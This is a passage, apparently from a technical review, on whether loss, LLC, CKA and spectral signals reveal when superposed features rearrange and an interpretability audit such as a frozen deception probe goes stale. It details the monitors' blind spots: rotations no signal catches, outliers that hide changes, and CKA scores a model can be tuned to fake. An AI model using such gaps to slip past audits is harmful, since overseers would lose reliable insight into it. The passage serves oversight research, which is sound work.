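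In the transitions that Chen and colleagues list, the estimated LLC rose whenever the loss dropped, so monitoring either signal would have caught them all. But the size of the change is a poor guide to the damage to an audit. The largest drop in loss, 0.049, comes when the fourth feature appears. Its arrow goes to the empty corner, and the three old probes still work, although the new feature has none yet. The drop to the pentagon is smaller, at 0.035, but breaks two of the four probes. In the last transition that training reached, the loss falls by 0.007 and no arrow has to move.

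The LLC has the same problem. In theory, it rises by 1.5 in that harmless last step, while Chen and colleagues estimate that it rises by about 2 from square to pentagon. Most LLC estimates are too noisy for any threshold to separate these two rises reliably. The squares have no exact value because the loss there is not smooth enough for the theory to apply. The negative estimates mentioned earlier matter less, because an alarm only needs the estimates to be in the right order.

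The rearrangements and signals match closely partly because the researchers counted only moves from the neighbourhood of one stalling point to that of another as transitions, and these moves normally lower the loss. They would not have counted a slow change of angle along a plateau, though such changes are possible. When only three features have arrows, for example, the loss is the same for every pattern in which neighbouring arrows are at least 90° apart, so the angles between them could slide from 90°, 90° and 180° to 120° each without changing the loss.

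### The missing hexagon

The hexagon has the lowest loss of all the patterns in the table. To find out when it dominates the Bayesian posterior, Chen and colleagues sampled networks from the posterior for different numbers of training examples, using ten datasets for each number. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the pattern and the number of positive biases. The free energy formula predicted a change from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and in the samples it happened between 600 and 700. Below 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, so the agreement between theory and experiment is weaker evidence there.

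SGD never made this step in Chen and colleagues' experiments, even though 1,000 training examples were more than enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. They suggest that the step may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment. In general, two regions of weights can be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, which the posterior does not have to cross.

A developer therefore cannot use Bayesian phase transitions to decide when to repeat an audit. They may still help identify which changes are possible, if Chen and colleagues are right that a Bayesian transition underlies each sudden change in training. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the transitions they observed. It was inconclusive for those two, which were both between incomplete squares.

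### A run in which the LLC fell

In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) report a similar network in which the LLC fell, so an alarm set only for a rising LLC, as these experiments might suggest, could miss a transition. The network also had six features in two dimensions. They trained it with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Each feature was absent from 99.9% of inputs, and errors counted less for each successive feature.

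Shirodkar and Narayanan wanted alternatives to the LLC that need less compute, and they tested two measures that don't require a random walk. The first is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations, which measures how far the activations extend in the direction where they extend least. It would be zero if all activations lay on one line through the origin. The second is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the loss gradients with respect to the activations. It is close to zero if there is a direction in which changing the activations hardly affects the loss. The main transition in their 20,000-step run came at about step 250.

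| Signal | Step 0 | Step 250 | Change | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0013 | 0.00082 | Falls by 37% | |
| Activation reading | 0.30 | 2.39 | Rises 8-fold | 1 ms |
| Gradient reading | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Falls 540-fold | 14 ms |
| LLC estimate | 0.243 | 0.075 | Falls 3.3-fold | 595 ms |

The two experiments differ in the optimiser, the rarity of the features and the weighting of errors. Chen and colleagues also followed a network from one plateau to the next, whereas the comparison here starts with an untrained network at step 0. Neither paper varies these conditions one at a time, so the reason for the opposite signs is unknown. It is safest to treat a large change in either direction as a possible warning sign.

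This run is weak evidence about rearrangement. It is a single run, and the comparison does not include the feature directions themselves. The period up to step 250 also shows an arrangement first forming in an untrained network, which has no earlier audit that could become outdated. An auditor needs to know how an existing arrangement changes.

The 8-fold rise may not be typical of later transitions either. For a regular polygon with *k* arrows of length *l*, the activation reading is proportional to *l*√*k*. From the square to the pentagon, *k* increases from 4 to 5 and *l* from 1 to 1.17, so the reading would rise by only about 30%.

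Both readings also have some of the blind spots described earlier. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change either reading, because it leaves singular values and eigenvalues unchanged. The readings also stay the same if feature 6 takes over the arrow of an equally common and important feature 5, because the pattern is still the same pentagon. Unlike CKA, the readings describe one checkpoint at a time, so they show only changes in the overall shape.

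The direction in which the readings move is no more dependable than that of the LLC. Shirodkar and Narayanan's theory implies that the two should shrink together as a network approaches a degenerate minimum, but in this run one rose and the other fell. They also trained networks of the same size on features of varying rarity, with five runs per setting, and compared the gradient reading with the smallest singular value of *W*. The average rank correlation between them was 0.84 when features were absent from 90% of inputs, but −0.68 when features were absent from only 5%.

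#### How likely is a common rotation?

A rotation of the whole pattern is the one change that none of the signals can detect, so it matters how often training produces one. In this toy network, the loss is the same at every angle for any batch of examples, so its slope in the direction of a rotation is zero and plain gradient descent does not push the pattern to turn. Adam can push it to turn, because it rescales the step for each weight separately and so treats some directions in the layer differently from others. Shirodkar and Narayanan mention this as a limit on their theory. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues measured how far the patterns turned in their runs, though this would be easy to do.

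#### Cost and sensitivity on other tasks

Shirodkar and Narayanan also compared the signals during grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to solving new examples. They used a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 97 and a small network that learns whether the product of three particular inputs out of thirty is positive or negative. They trained each network 30 times.

On the second network, the activation reading took 38 milliseconds per checkpoint and the gradient reading took 16, compared with 4.9 seconds for the LLC, which needed 4,400 forward and backward passes. The gradient reading loses its advantage in wide layers because the time to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the width.

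Around the jump in accuracy, the LLC changed by a factor of only 1.02 in the transformer and 1.04 in the other network. The transformer's change is about as large as the sampling noise in a single estimate. The strength of the gradients along the least-used activation direction changed by factors of about 220 and 30. But the LLC had already changed by factors of 4.0 and 3.6 before the jump. This fits the earlier finding that the general mechanism forms during the delay, and it means an LLC alarm could have gone off before test accuracy improved.

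Shirodkar and Narayanan point out that the LLC is meant to compare the overall complexity of models, so a small change at the jump doesn't mean that the estimate failed. A huge change in a spectral reading doesn't mean that an audit failed either, and they did not check this by fitting probes before the jump and testing them afterwards.

### Rearrangement without a sudden drop

In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, the inputs are the features. Graph neural networks can be used to test a case where the network must first construct its features. They process data made of connected nodes. Each node repeatedly combines its activations with those of its neighbours, and the network then pools the activations of all the nodes into one list for the whole graph. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) trained such networks on chains of twenty nodes. Each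 node belonged to one of sixteen types or to none, and the network had to report which types occurred on two neighbouring nodes.

Because Pertl and colleagues knew which classes each graph belonged to, they could find a direction for each of the sixteen classes by averaging the activations of graphs that belonged only to that class. They then tracked two measures. The first, the superposition index, is the number of learned features divided by the number of dimensions the features effectively use. The second measures how much the directions overlap, with 0 for the best possible packing and 1 for random directions.

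In runs that overfitted, meaning that the network went on improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones, they found the same four stages:

- Features appear. The network uses more dimensions, so the superposition index falls, but the directions overlap more.
- The features suddenly crowd into fewer dimensions, and the index jumps.
- One or two weak dimensions become active again, and the features spread out smoothly. Both measures fall.
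- The arrangement settles. The training loss continues to drift down and the test loss continues to rise.

The crowding almost always began at about the time the test loss started to rise. A developer watching that loss would therefore have had a warning, but they would have seen it fall and then rise, rather than plateau and then drop as Elhage and colleagues saw. The warning also depends on overfitting, so training on a steady supply of fresh data might not produce it. Pertl and colleagues report no matching change in either loss during the smooth repacking that follows, although the angles between features change then too.

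They explain the sudden crowding by how ReLU works. If one dimension is negative for every graph in the dataset, ReLU sets it to zero for all of them, and the dimension disappears from the representation at once. The later spreading out has no such abrupt mechanism. They call their account of the stages non-rigorous. They did not estimate the LLC, so these experiments don't show whether it would have changed during the repacking.

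Some runs stayed in a few dimensions for most of training. In these, the smallest singular values of the pooled activations rose briefly and then fell back. Pertl and colleagues argue that moving one feature into an unused dimension at first increases the loss, because the features point away from one another, which helps the network rule out wrong classes. Training then pushes the feature back. An alarm based on the smallest singular value could go off at each of these brief rises, even though the network returned to its earlier arrangement.

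### Many features and a smooth loss

Steps in the loss are easy to see when there are only six features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, used 1,024 features, some much more common than others. Their network learns to multiply each feature by a given factor, its importance, using a layer with fewer dimensions than features. They compared it with a network that has one dimension per feature.

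Without superposition, the network learns the common features first and the rare ones later. If feature *i* has a learning speed *r*ᵢ, the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−*r*ᵢ*t*) of it by time *t*. In one snapshot from the middle of training, it had learned about 400 features and hardly begun on the rest. Yet the total loss showed no steps. It fell in proportion to *t*^(−α), where

α = (*a* + 2*b* − 1) / *a*.

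Here *a* describes how quickly the features become rarer along the list, and *b* how quickly they become less important. With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0, α is about 0.09, so doubling the training time reduces the loss by only 6%.

With superposition, the network learned all the features at similar speeds, and α was close to 1 whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Doubling the training time then roughly halves the loss, until the network reaches the limit set by its smaller number of dimensions. Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mix of common and rare features in every dimension of the compressed layer, which prevents the network from finishing learning one feature before starting on the next.

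The loss is a smooth power law in both cases, so its smoothness comes from adding up many small contributions rather than from superposition. With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0, the hundredth most common feature accounts for about 0.1% of the loss at the start of training, so the drop would be barely visible even if the network learned that feature all at once. When features arrive in order of frequency, the time since training began also gives an idea of which ones the network has just learned, but this clue is lost when they all improve together.

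However, these experiments are mainly about learning speed. In most runs, the feature directions in the compressed layer were random and fixed, and only the weights that process them changed. A probe on that layer would therefore have worked throughout training, even as the loss fell steeply, and a developer who repeated the audit in response to the drop would have done so unnecessarily.

In further runs, Chen, Chen and colleagues let training change the directions as well. The loss followed nearly the same power law, with α between 0.99 and 1.08, and ended only slightly lower. Any rearrangement in these runs happened while the loss curve stayed smooth. But they did not report how far the directions moved, so this is only a sign that gradual rearrangement is possible.

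### Do arrangements settle?

If features stopped moving after a certain point in training, an audit made later would be much safer. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, offer a theory of what a settled arrangement looks like. It builds on a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

*W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has *D* = 1. When *k* features form a regular polygon, each feature has *D* = 2/*k*, which is 0.5 in the square, 0.4 in the pentagon and about 0.33 in the hexagon.

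These shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the layer, in all three polygons. In 3,200 trained networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, Ivanov and colleagues found that the shares also added up to about the number of dimensions. The total therefore can't show when an audit must be redone, because it stays the same while features appear and old probes fail. The individual shares do change when a feature joins, but calculating them requires the feature directions, which in a language model are what an audit is meant to find.

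Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total exactly equals the number of dimensions, the features fall into separate groups, each with its own subspace at right angles to the others. The features in a group cover its subspace evenly. For example, three features might form a triangle in one plane, while two others point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Features interfere only within their own group. A rearrangement confined to one group's subspace would therefore leave the probes for all other groups intact, and a developer who knew the groups could repeat just part of the audit. The real networks fitted this pattern less well when features were very rare, which is when superposition is most useful. A few features then spread over several groups.

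Ivanov and colleagues describe these arrangements as stable points of gradient descent in one place but call their stability a hypothesis in another. If they are stable, small disturbances should die out, and a settled layer should keep its arrangement as long as the data and the loss function stay the same. It would then make more sense to time an audit to a change of data, such as the start of fine-tuning, than to a particular number of steps. Even a stable arrangement could still rotate as a whole, because gradient descent does not correct a rotation that leaves the loss unchanged.

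### What changes with size

With only six features in two dimensions, learning one more feature changes the network a lot. When it adds a fifth feature to the four arranged in a square, the loss falls by a third and the network has to move arrows that it already uses. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of toy network with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present in an average input. They varied the number of dimensions and examined each network after 30,000 training steps.

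In narrow networks, some features had clear directions and others had almost none, although all of them were equally common. With more dimensions, the share of represented features rose continuously until every feature had a direction. The loss curve bent at that point but did not jump. Guo and colleagues contrast this with the polygons and other regular shapes of small networks. In large networks, they could predict the loss quite well by treating the directions as nearly random.

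This compares finished networks of different widths, so it does not show how one network changes during training. It does suggest that the staircase in Chen and colleagues' runs may be a product of small size, because adding one feature to five is a large change, while adding one to 5,000 affects the average loss very little. In the narrow networks, many represented features could also be swapped for unrepresented ones without changing the loss. Each swap would make one old probe read the wrong feature, as in the pentagon.

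Tiny networks are most useful as counterexamples. A single pentagon refutes the claim that a rising LLC always means a rearrangement, because the arrangement is known exactly and no hidden feature can explain the result. Successes are harder to generalize to larger models. The loss and the LLC registered every transition that Chen and colleagues listed, but each feature in that network accounts for a sixth of the inputs. A developer cannot learn from these networks how often either signal would miss a change to one feature among thousands.

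## Similarity scores tested on superposed representations

The toy-network experiments above tracked the loss and the LLC but did not compute CKA or SVCCA. Two other studies test how superposition affects similarity scores by comparing separately trained networks that represent the same features in different arrangements. This comparison shows the effect at its largest, because a single network normally keeps most of its arrangement over a few training steps.

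### Matching neurons one to one

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studies similarity scores that pair individual neurons across two networks. The simplest is the average correlation over the pairs, which are chosen to make the total correlation as high as possible.

Two networks can represent the same features and still get a low similarity score. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its partner in the other network mixes *n* features equally, including that one, their correlation is 1/√*n*, or about 0.58 for three features. If one neuron mixes features 1 and 2 equally and its partner mixes features 2 and 3 equally, their correlation is ½.

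Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points to find out whether training produces such mismatches. Each network had 8, 16 or 32 neurons to represent 64 features, each present in 10% of inputs. They could read from the weights which features both networks in a pair represented and how each network spread them over its neurons. Almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

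They then trained an SAE with 64 entries on each network's activations and matched the entries instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It came close to 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features. The score fell with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

The pattern was similar but less consistent in two kinds of image classifier, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. SAE codes raised the score in a deep layer of both and in a middle layer of the transformer, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that this layer had little superposition to undo, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true features of these classifiers, and that an SAE may build a new representation rather than uncover the existing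 one.

Linear regression, which predicts one network's neurons from the other's, is less affected by superposition because it can recombine the features. Replacing only the predicting network's neurons with SAE codes generally improved the predictions. Using SAE codes for both networks made the predictions worse than using raw neurons, except in the toy pair with 32 neurons. So a developer cannot assume that SAE codes will make every similarity score more accurate.

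Neuron matching has an advantage over CKA because it depends on the axes. If the pentagon from the earlier examples turns by 45°, CKA stays at 1 but the matching score drops to 0.71. Within one network, each neuron can be compared directly with itself at an earlier checkpoint, without searching for pairs. That correlation is 0 for every neuron after the 90° turn, which the loss, the LLC, CKA and SVCCA all fail to detect.

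### Why compression lowers CKA

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, extended the question to CKA, linear regression and representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that correlates two tables of similarities between inputs. Let *G* be the table of dot products between every pair of feature directions in a network. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs both CKA and RSA approach

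⟨*G*₁, *G*₂⟩ / ( ‖*G*₁‖ · ‖*G*₂‖ ).

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results, so the score is the cosine similarity between the tables. Two networks with identical features get a low score if different pairs of features overlap in each network.

If the two networks represent the same *n* features in *m* dimensions, with random directions that are independent between the networks, the expected score is about *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 0.09. Linear regression would explain only about 10% of the variance, so realignment would also fail. Liu and colleagues simulated 200 pairs of random arrangements at each size, and all three scores closely followed the formulas.

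Such a network still contains the features. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of dimensions needed to recover *k* active features out of *n* is roughly proportional to *k* ln(*n*/*k*). For 8 active features out of 1,000, this expression is about 39, and in 39 dimensions the expected CKA is only 0.04.

Liu and colleagues confirmed this with networks that learned to compress and recover 1,024 features. Regression scores from raw activations fell as the number of dimensions fell, while scores from the recovered features stayed near 1 as long as recovery was possible. These networks had trained on the true features. SAEs trained only on the activations regained much of the lost similarity, but under favourable conditions, because Liu and colleagues gave them the correct number of features and the correct number active at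 a time.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from the pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, one layer's SAE codes predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. But the team trained the two SAEs together, partly on this prediction, and the codes had twice as many dimensions as the activations. Either factor could explain some of the improvement without superposition.

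CKA can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. If feature directions are random, two networks that represent the same 1,000 features, one in 450 dimensions and the other in 150, have an expected CKA of about 0.20. Two networks with 450 dimensions each that share only 700 of their 1,000 features score higher, at about 0.22. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in their simulations.

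### Repacked features and replaced features

A drop in CKA during training may therefore mean that the network has repacked the same features. In that case, a claim that the model represents deception would still be true, but a frozen probe for deception could be out of date. If the network has replaced some features with others, the claim may be wrong too.

The CKA formula also shows roughly how large the drop would be. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 equally variable features as random directions in 100 dimensions.

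| Change between checkpoints | Expected CKA | Frozen probes |
|---|---|---|
| One feature moves to a new random direction | 0.998 | One fails |
| Ten features move to new random directions | 0.982 | Ten fail |
| Ten new features replace ten old ones, in new random directions | 0.981 | Ten fail |
| Every feature turns by 26°, each in its own random direction | 0.83 | All read their own feature at 90% strength |
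| Every feature moves to a new random direction | 0.09 | All fail |

Moving ten features and replacing ten features give almost the same CKA, so the score cannot distinguish the two. Fitting a new SAE at each checkpoint and comparing the codes might tell them apart, but that would mean redoing one of the more demanding parts of the audit. The table also confirms, on a larger scale, the pattern suggested by the polygons. CKA hardly changes when a few probes go stale, but it falls a lot when all the features shift modestly.

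### Outliers and tuned scores

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that CKA scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to superposition. The paper proves that if one copies a set of activations and moves some of the points far enough in one direction, CKA between the original and the copy usually falls close to zero. Moving a single point is enough, because that point then accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy.

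For example, if the activations for 10,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 dimensions, moving one of them by 32 times the typical distance from the centre lowers CKA to about 0.67, and moving it by 100 times that distance lowers CKA to 0.10. All probes still give the same readings for the other 9,999 inputs. An outlier can also hide a change. If the same input lies at 100 times the typical distance in both checkpoints, CKA is about 0.97 even when the activations for all other inputs are unrelated between the two checkpoints.

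Some language models have activations this extreme. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the models with large values, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in some middle layers. To correct for this, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before calculating CKA. *LastOPD* (2026) calculates CKA both with and without the 1% most active dimensions. Calculating both seems safer for an alarm, since an audited feature may lie partly in the removed dimensions.

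Moving a whole group of points can also cause a false alarm. Davari and colleagues took a small image classifier's activations for 10,000 images and found flat boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved some of the activations without letting them cross a boundary. CKA quickly fell to nearly zero, but the old boundaries still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly, so a frozen linear probe would have continued to work.

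High scores can be just as misleading. Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of a normally trained classifier, one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. They found high CKA between them, even though their filters looked very different. They also cite earlier work in which deleting low-variance directions made probes much less accurate but barely changed CKA.

Davari and colleagues then tuned a classifier to produce chosen tables of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Some of the target tables formed pictures of a carrot, a goblin or a Christmas tree. The tuned networks' scores came close to these pictures, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. A network tuned for high scores between all its layers had moved part of one class far away from the rest, much as their theorem describes.

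Language models can also learn to produce misleading CKA scores. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes models that reached a low CKA with each other while their outputs remained very similar. Ordinary training does not optimize for this, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the changes they studied. The risk is greater if a developer adds a CKA penalty during fine-tuning to keep the model close to its audited version. The model might then maintain a high score without preserving the directions that the probes read.

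### Too few inputs or neurons

Testing on few inputs makes uncorrected CKA too high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared unrelated tables of random numbers for 1,024 inputs. One table had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns in the second table, although the correct value was always zero. An approximation cited in the paper gives 0.50 when both tables have 1,024 columns and 0.71 when the second has 250,000.

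The bias arises because CKA includes the similarity of each input to itself, which is high in any representation. The usual correction leaves out these comparisons and adjusts for centring. In Murphy and colleagues' test, the corrected score stayed near zero at every size. They also recommend recalculating CKA after shuffling the inputs for one of the two representations. When they compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, shuffling did not change the uncorrected score, so that score did not reflect shared responses to the images.

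*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilizes at about 10,000 images for vision models. If that many activations do not fit in memory, developers can use the method in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which estimates CKA from small batches and excludes each input's similarity to itself. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) points out that SVCCA has a similar upward bias when the number of dimensions approaches the number of inputs.

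Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate that even after the correction for inputs, the expected score is the true CKA multiplied by about

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/*Q*₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/*Q*₂) ).

Here *Q* is the number of neurons recorded from each network, and γ is the effective number of dimensions its activations spread over. With 200 neurons from each of two perfectly matching 300-dimensional representations, the score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues' own estimator also leaves out each neuron's comparison with itself. Its score came close to 1 in their simulations, but they acknowledge a small bias remains.

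Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator can remove this bias in every case. In their counterexample, all neurons in the first network respond to the inputs in the same way. In the second network, a proportion *p* respond in that way and the rest in an unrelated way. The true CKA is

*p* / √(2*p*² − 2*p* + 1).

The average result of any estimator based on a sample of *N* neurons from the second network is a polynomial in *p*, because the number of neurons of each kind follows a binomial distribution. The formula above is not a polynomial, so no such estimator can match it on average for all values of *p*.

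The distance in the title of their paper avoids this problem. CKA divides the match between two tables of similarities by the size of each table. The distance subtracts one table from the other and measures the size of the difference. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimator, whose variance is at most

*C* · (*D*²ε + ε²), with ε = 1/*M* + 1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂.

*D* is the true distance, *M* the number of inputs, *N*₁ and *N*₂ the numbers of neurons, and *C* a constant that depends on how extreme the activations get. The estimate becomes more precise as the two representations become more alike, which would suit comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints. But when the distance is close to zero, resampling the data, the usual way to estimate its uncertainty, is unreliable, so Xiong and colleagues recommend a permutation test.

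Unlike CKA, the distance changes when all activations grow by the same factor. Xiong and colleagues note that this may be a drawback, but it could help an auditor, because a frozen probe's threshold is set for a particular scale. The distance still doesn't change when the activations rotate, since it uses the same dot products between inputs as CKA.

### Comparing a network with its earlier self

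Several of these faults matter mainly when comparing different networks. A developer comparing two checkpoints of one network can record every neuron in a layer, which avoids the bias from sampling neurons. The corrections for that bias assume that the two sets of neurons are separate samples, so they could overcorrect when applied to the same neurons at two checkpoints. The two checkpoints also don't start from independent arrangements. If the network has not changed between them, uncorrected CKA is exactly 1 for any number of inputs, and superposition alone cannot lower it.

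The bias from too few inputs still matters because it makes changes look smaller. In the earlier example, unrelated activations score 0.8, so the score only drops from 1 to 0.8 between no change and complete change. Correcting this bias restores the full range.

Outliers are a problem in both kinds of comparison. Between checkpoints, an extreme activation that stays the same can hide a rearrangement, and one that appears or grows during training can trigger a false alarm. Comparisons between checkpoints can also still confuse repacked features with replaced ones.

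A threshold that works for one layer may not work for another. If 100 of 1,000 features move to new random directions, the expected CKA is 0.83 in a layer with 100 dimensions but 0.87 in one with 500. Kornblith and colleagues observed a related effect between separately trained networks, whose CKA approached 1 as their layers became wider. Developers would therefore have to set a separate threshold for each layer, ideally by checking how far CKA falls before the probes on that layer start to fail.

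## Small transformers watched from the start of training

Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Small ones take little enough compute that researchers can train several, save checkpoints from the first step onwards, and measure the signals and some of the internals at each checkpoint. Researchers don't have a full list of the models' features, so they track things they can define in advance, such as which positions an attention head attends to or how well the model predicts a certain kind of text. The runs below test the loss and the LLC, but not the similarity scores.

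### Stages in the LLC curve

Hoogland and colleagues trained two models. The first is a language model with about 3 million parameters. It has two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately. They chose this design because earlier work had shown that induction heads form in it. The second has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression. Each input is a list of pairs (*x*, *y*) that follow a linear rule with some noise. The rule changes from list to list, so the model has to work it out from the examples to predict the next *y*.

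They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, restarting the sampler with the same random seed each time. The sampler therefore used the same batches and noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother. To divide training into stages, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked a boundary wherever the slope was zero. When a rising curve levels off briefly, its slope may come close to zero without reaching it, so they also accepted points where the curve was locally flattest and its slope was below a small tolerance.

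The procedure uses the slope against log *t*, which is *t* times the ordinary slope. The same change per step therefore counts ten times as much at step 10,000 as at step 1,000. Hoogland and colleagues chose logarithmic time because the LLC changes more slowly later in training.

The procedure divided the language model's training into five stages. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
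|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the model starts to learn from its context |
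| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | No significant change found |

Separate measurements provide the evidence for each stage. The model's predictions matched the frequencies of token pairs most closely around step 900. Removing positional information did not change the loss before then but increased it afterwards. In stages LM3 and LM4, two kinds of attention head combine to form the induction circuit. First-layer heads copy information about the previous token to each position, and second-layer heads use it to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The model became better at completing the name "Dursley" from its first letter after the name had appeared once in the text.

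The LLC fell during LM3 even though the model was acquiring part of a new mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may be related to interaction between heads, but they don't know. An alarm set only for a rising LLC would have missed the change, as it would have in the run by Shirodkar and Narayanan.

An alarm based on the loss would have done worse. Hoogland and colleagues report that the loss clearly shows the first two boundaries in the regression model, but not those in the language model. They repeated the language model's training with four other random seeds and found LM1 to LM4 every time. In three of the five runs, the procedure also split LM5 in two. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. A developer who relied on the procedure would still have had to decide whether to repeat the audit at the extra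 boundary.

#### Early connections inside LM2

The composition score measures how strongly one head writes to the directions in the residual stream that a later head reads from. During LM2, this score began to rise between the heads that would later form the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit starts to form before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change. The score may start rising only shortly before the attention patterns change, since they also saw some first-layer heads attend slightly more to the previous token during LM2.

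This matters for an alarm because LM2 lasts 5,600 steps and has no boundary inside it. If an auditor had mapped the connections between heads at step 900 and waited for the next boundary, at step 6,500, part of the map could have been out of date well before then.

Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of learning from context, to appear as separate stages in the LLC curve. They also say their measures may have missed other developments. The lack of a stage boundary, like the uneventful record of LM5, is therefore weak evidence that an audit still holds.

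#### The regression model

The regression model also went through five stages:

- **LR1 (to step 1,000):** it predicts values near zero, the best guess without looking at the examples.
- **LR2 (to 40,000):** it learns to use the examples.
- **LR3 and LR4 (to 126,000 and 320,000):** it continues to improve on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones. The LLC falls a long way.
- **LR5 (to the end):** Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

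During LR3 and LR4, many of the weights that scale the final layer's dimensions shrank to zero, so the model's output came to depend on only a few dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, because weights that feed the unused dimensions no longer affect the output.

They also tested a simpler measure of the loss surface, based on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalues give the steepest curvature. These statistics missed three of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose again.

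Both analyses used complete training runs. The smoothing at each checkpoint uses estimates from later ones, and the end of a plateau is clear only once the curve moves again. An alarm running during training would not have this later data, so these experiments probably overstate how quickly it could detect a new stage.

### General solutions that do not last

In the regression model above, every list follows a new rule. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead drew each rule from a fixed set of *M* rules. A model can then solve the task in two ways. It can fit a rule to the examples with ridge regression, which works for any rule. Or it can memorise the *M* rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The second solution is more accurate on the training rules but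 less accurate on new ones.

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on 1 to 32,768 rules, and also with a new rule for every list. With very few rules, the models went straight to the memorised solution. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

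An auditor who examined one of these intermediate models at the right moment could have reported that it used a general method, and further training would have made the report wrong. The training loss does not show that the general method is disappearing, because the memorised solution does better on the training rules. This advantage shrinks as *M* grows, so even the improvement in loss becomes hard to see. A test on new rules would reveal the change, but the developer would have to know to run it.

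Carroll and colleagues detected the shift without specifying either solution. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 lists, pooled the results from all the runs and looked for the main directions of variation. The second direction largely matched the difference between the two solutions. But this method needs a family of training runs, which the developer of a large model will rarely have.

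They explain the switch by the trade-off between loss and complexity described earlier. Training would favour ridge regression at first because it is simpler, and the memorised solution later because it is more accurate. Their LLC estimates fit this account fairly well. The memorised solution's LLC rose with *M* and overtook ridge regression's at about the values of *M* where the temporary solution began to appear. However, the memorised solution's LLC unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules.

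These estimates come from fully trained models, a different one for each *M*, so they show that the two solutions differ in complexity but not that a single model's LLC would have changed during the switch. The theory also predicts that the other solution should always replace ridge regression if training goes on long enough, but above the threshold this never happened. Carroll and colleagues could not establish why. The toy network's missing hexagon is a similar mismatch.

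### LLCs for single heads

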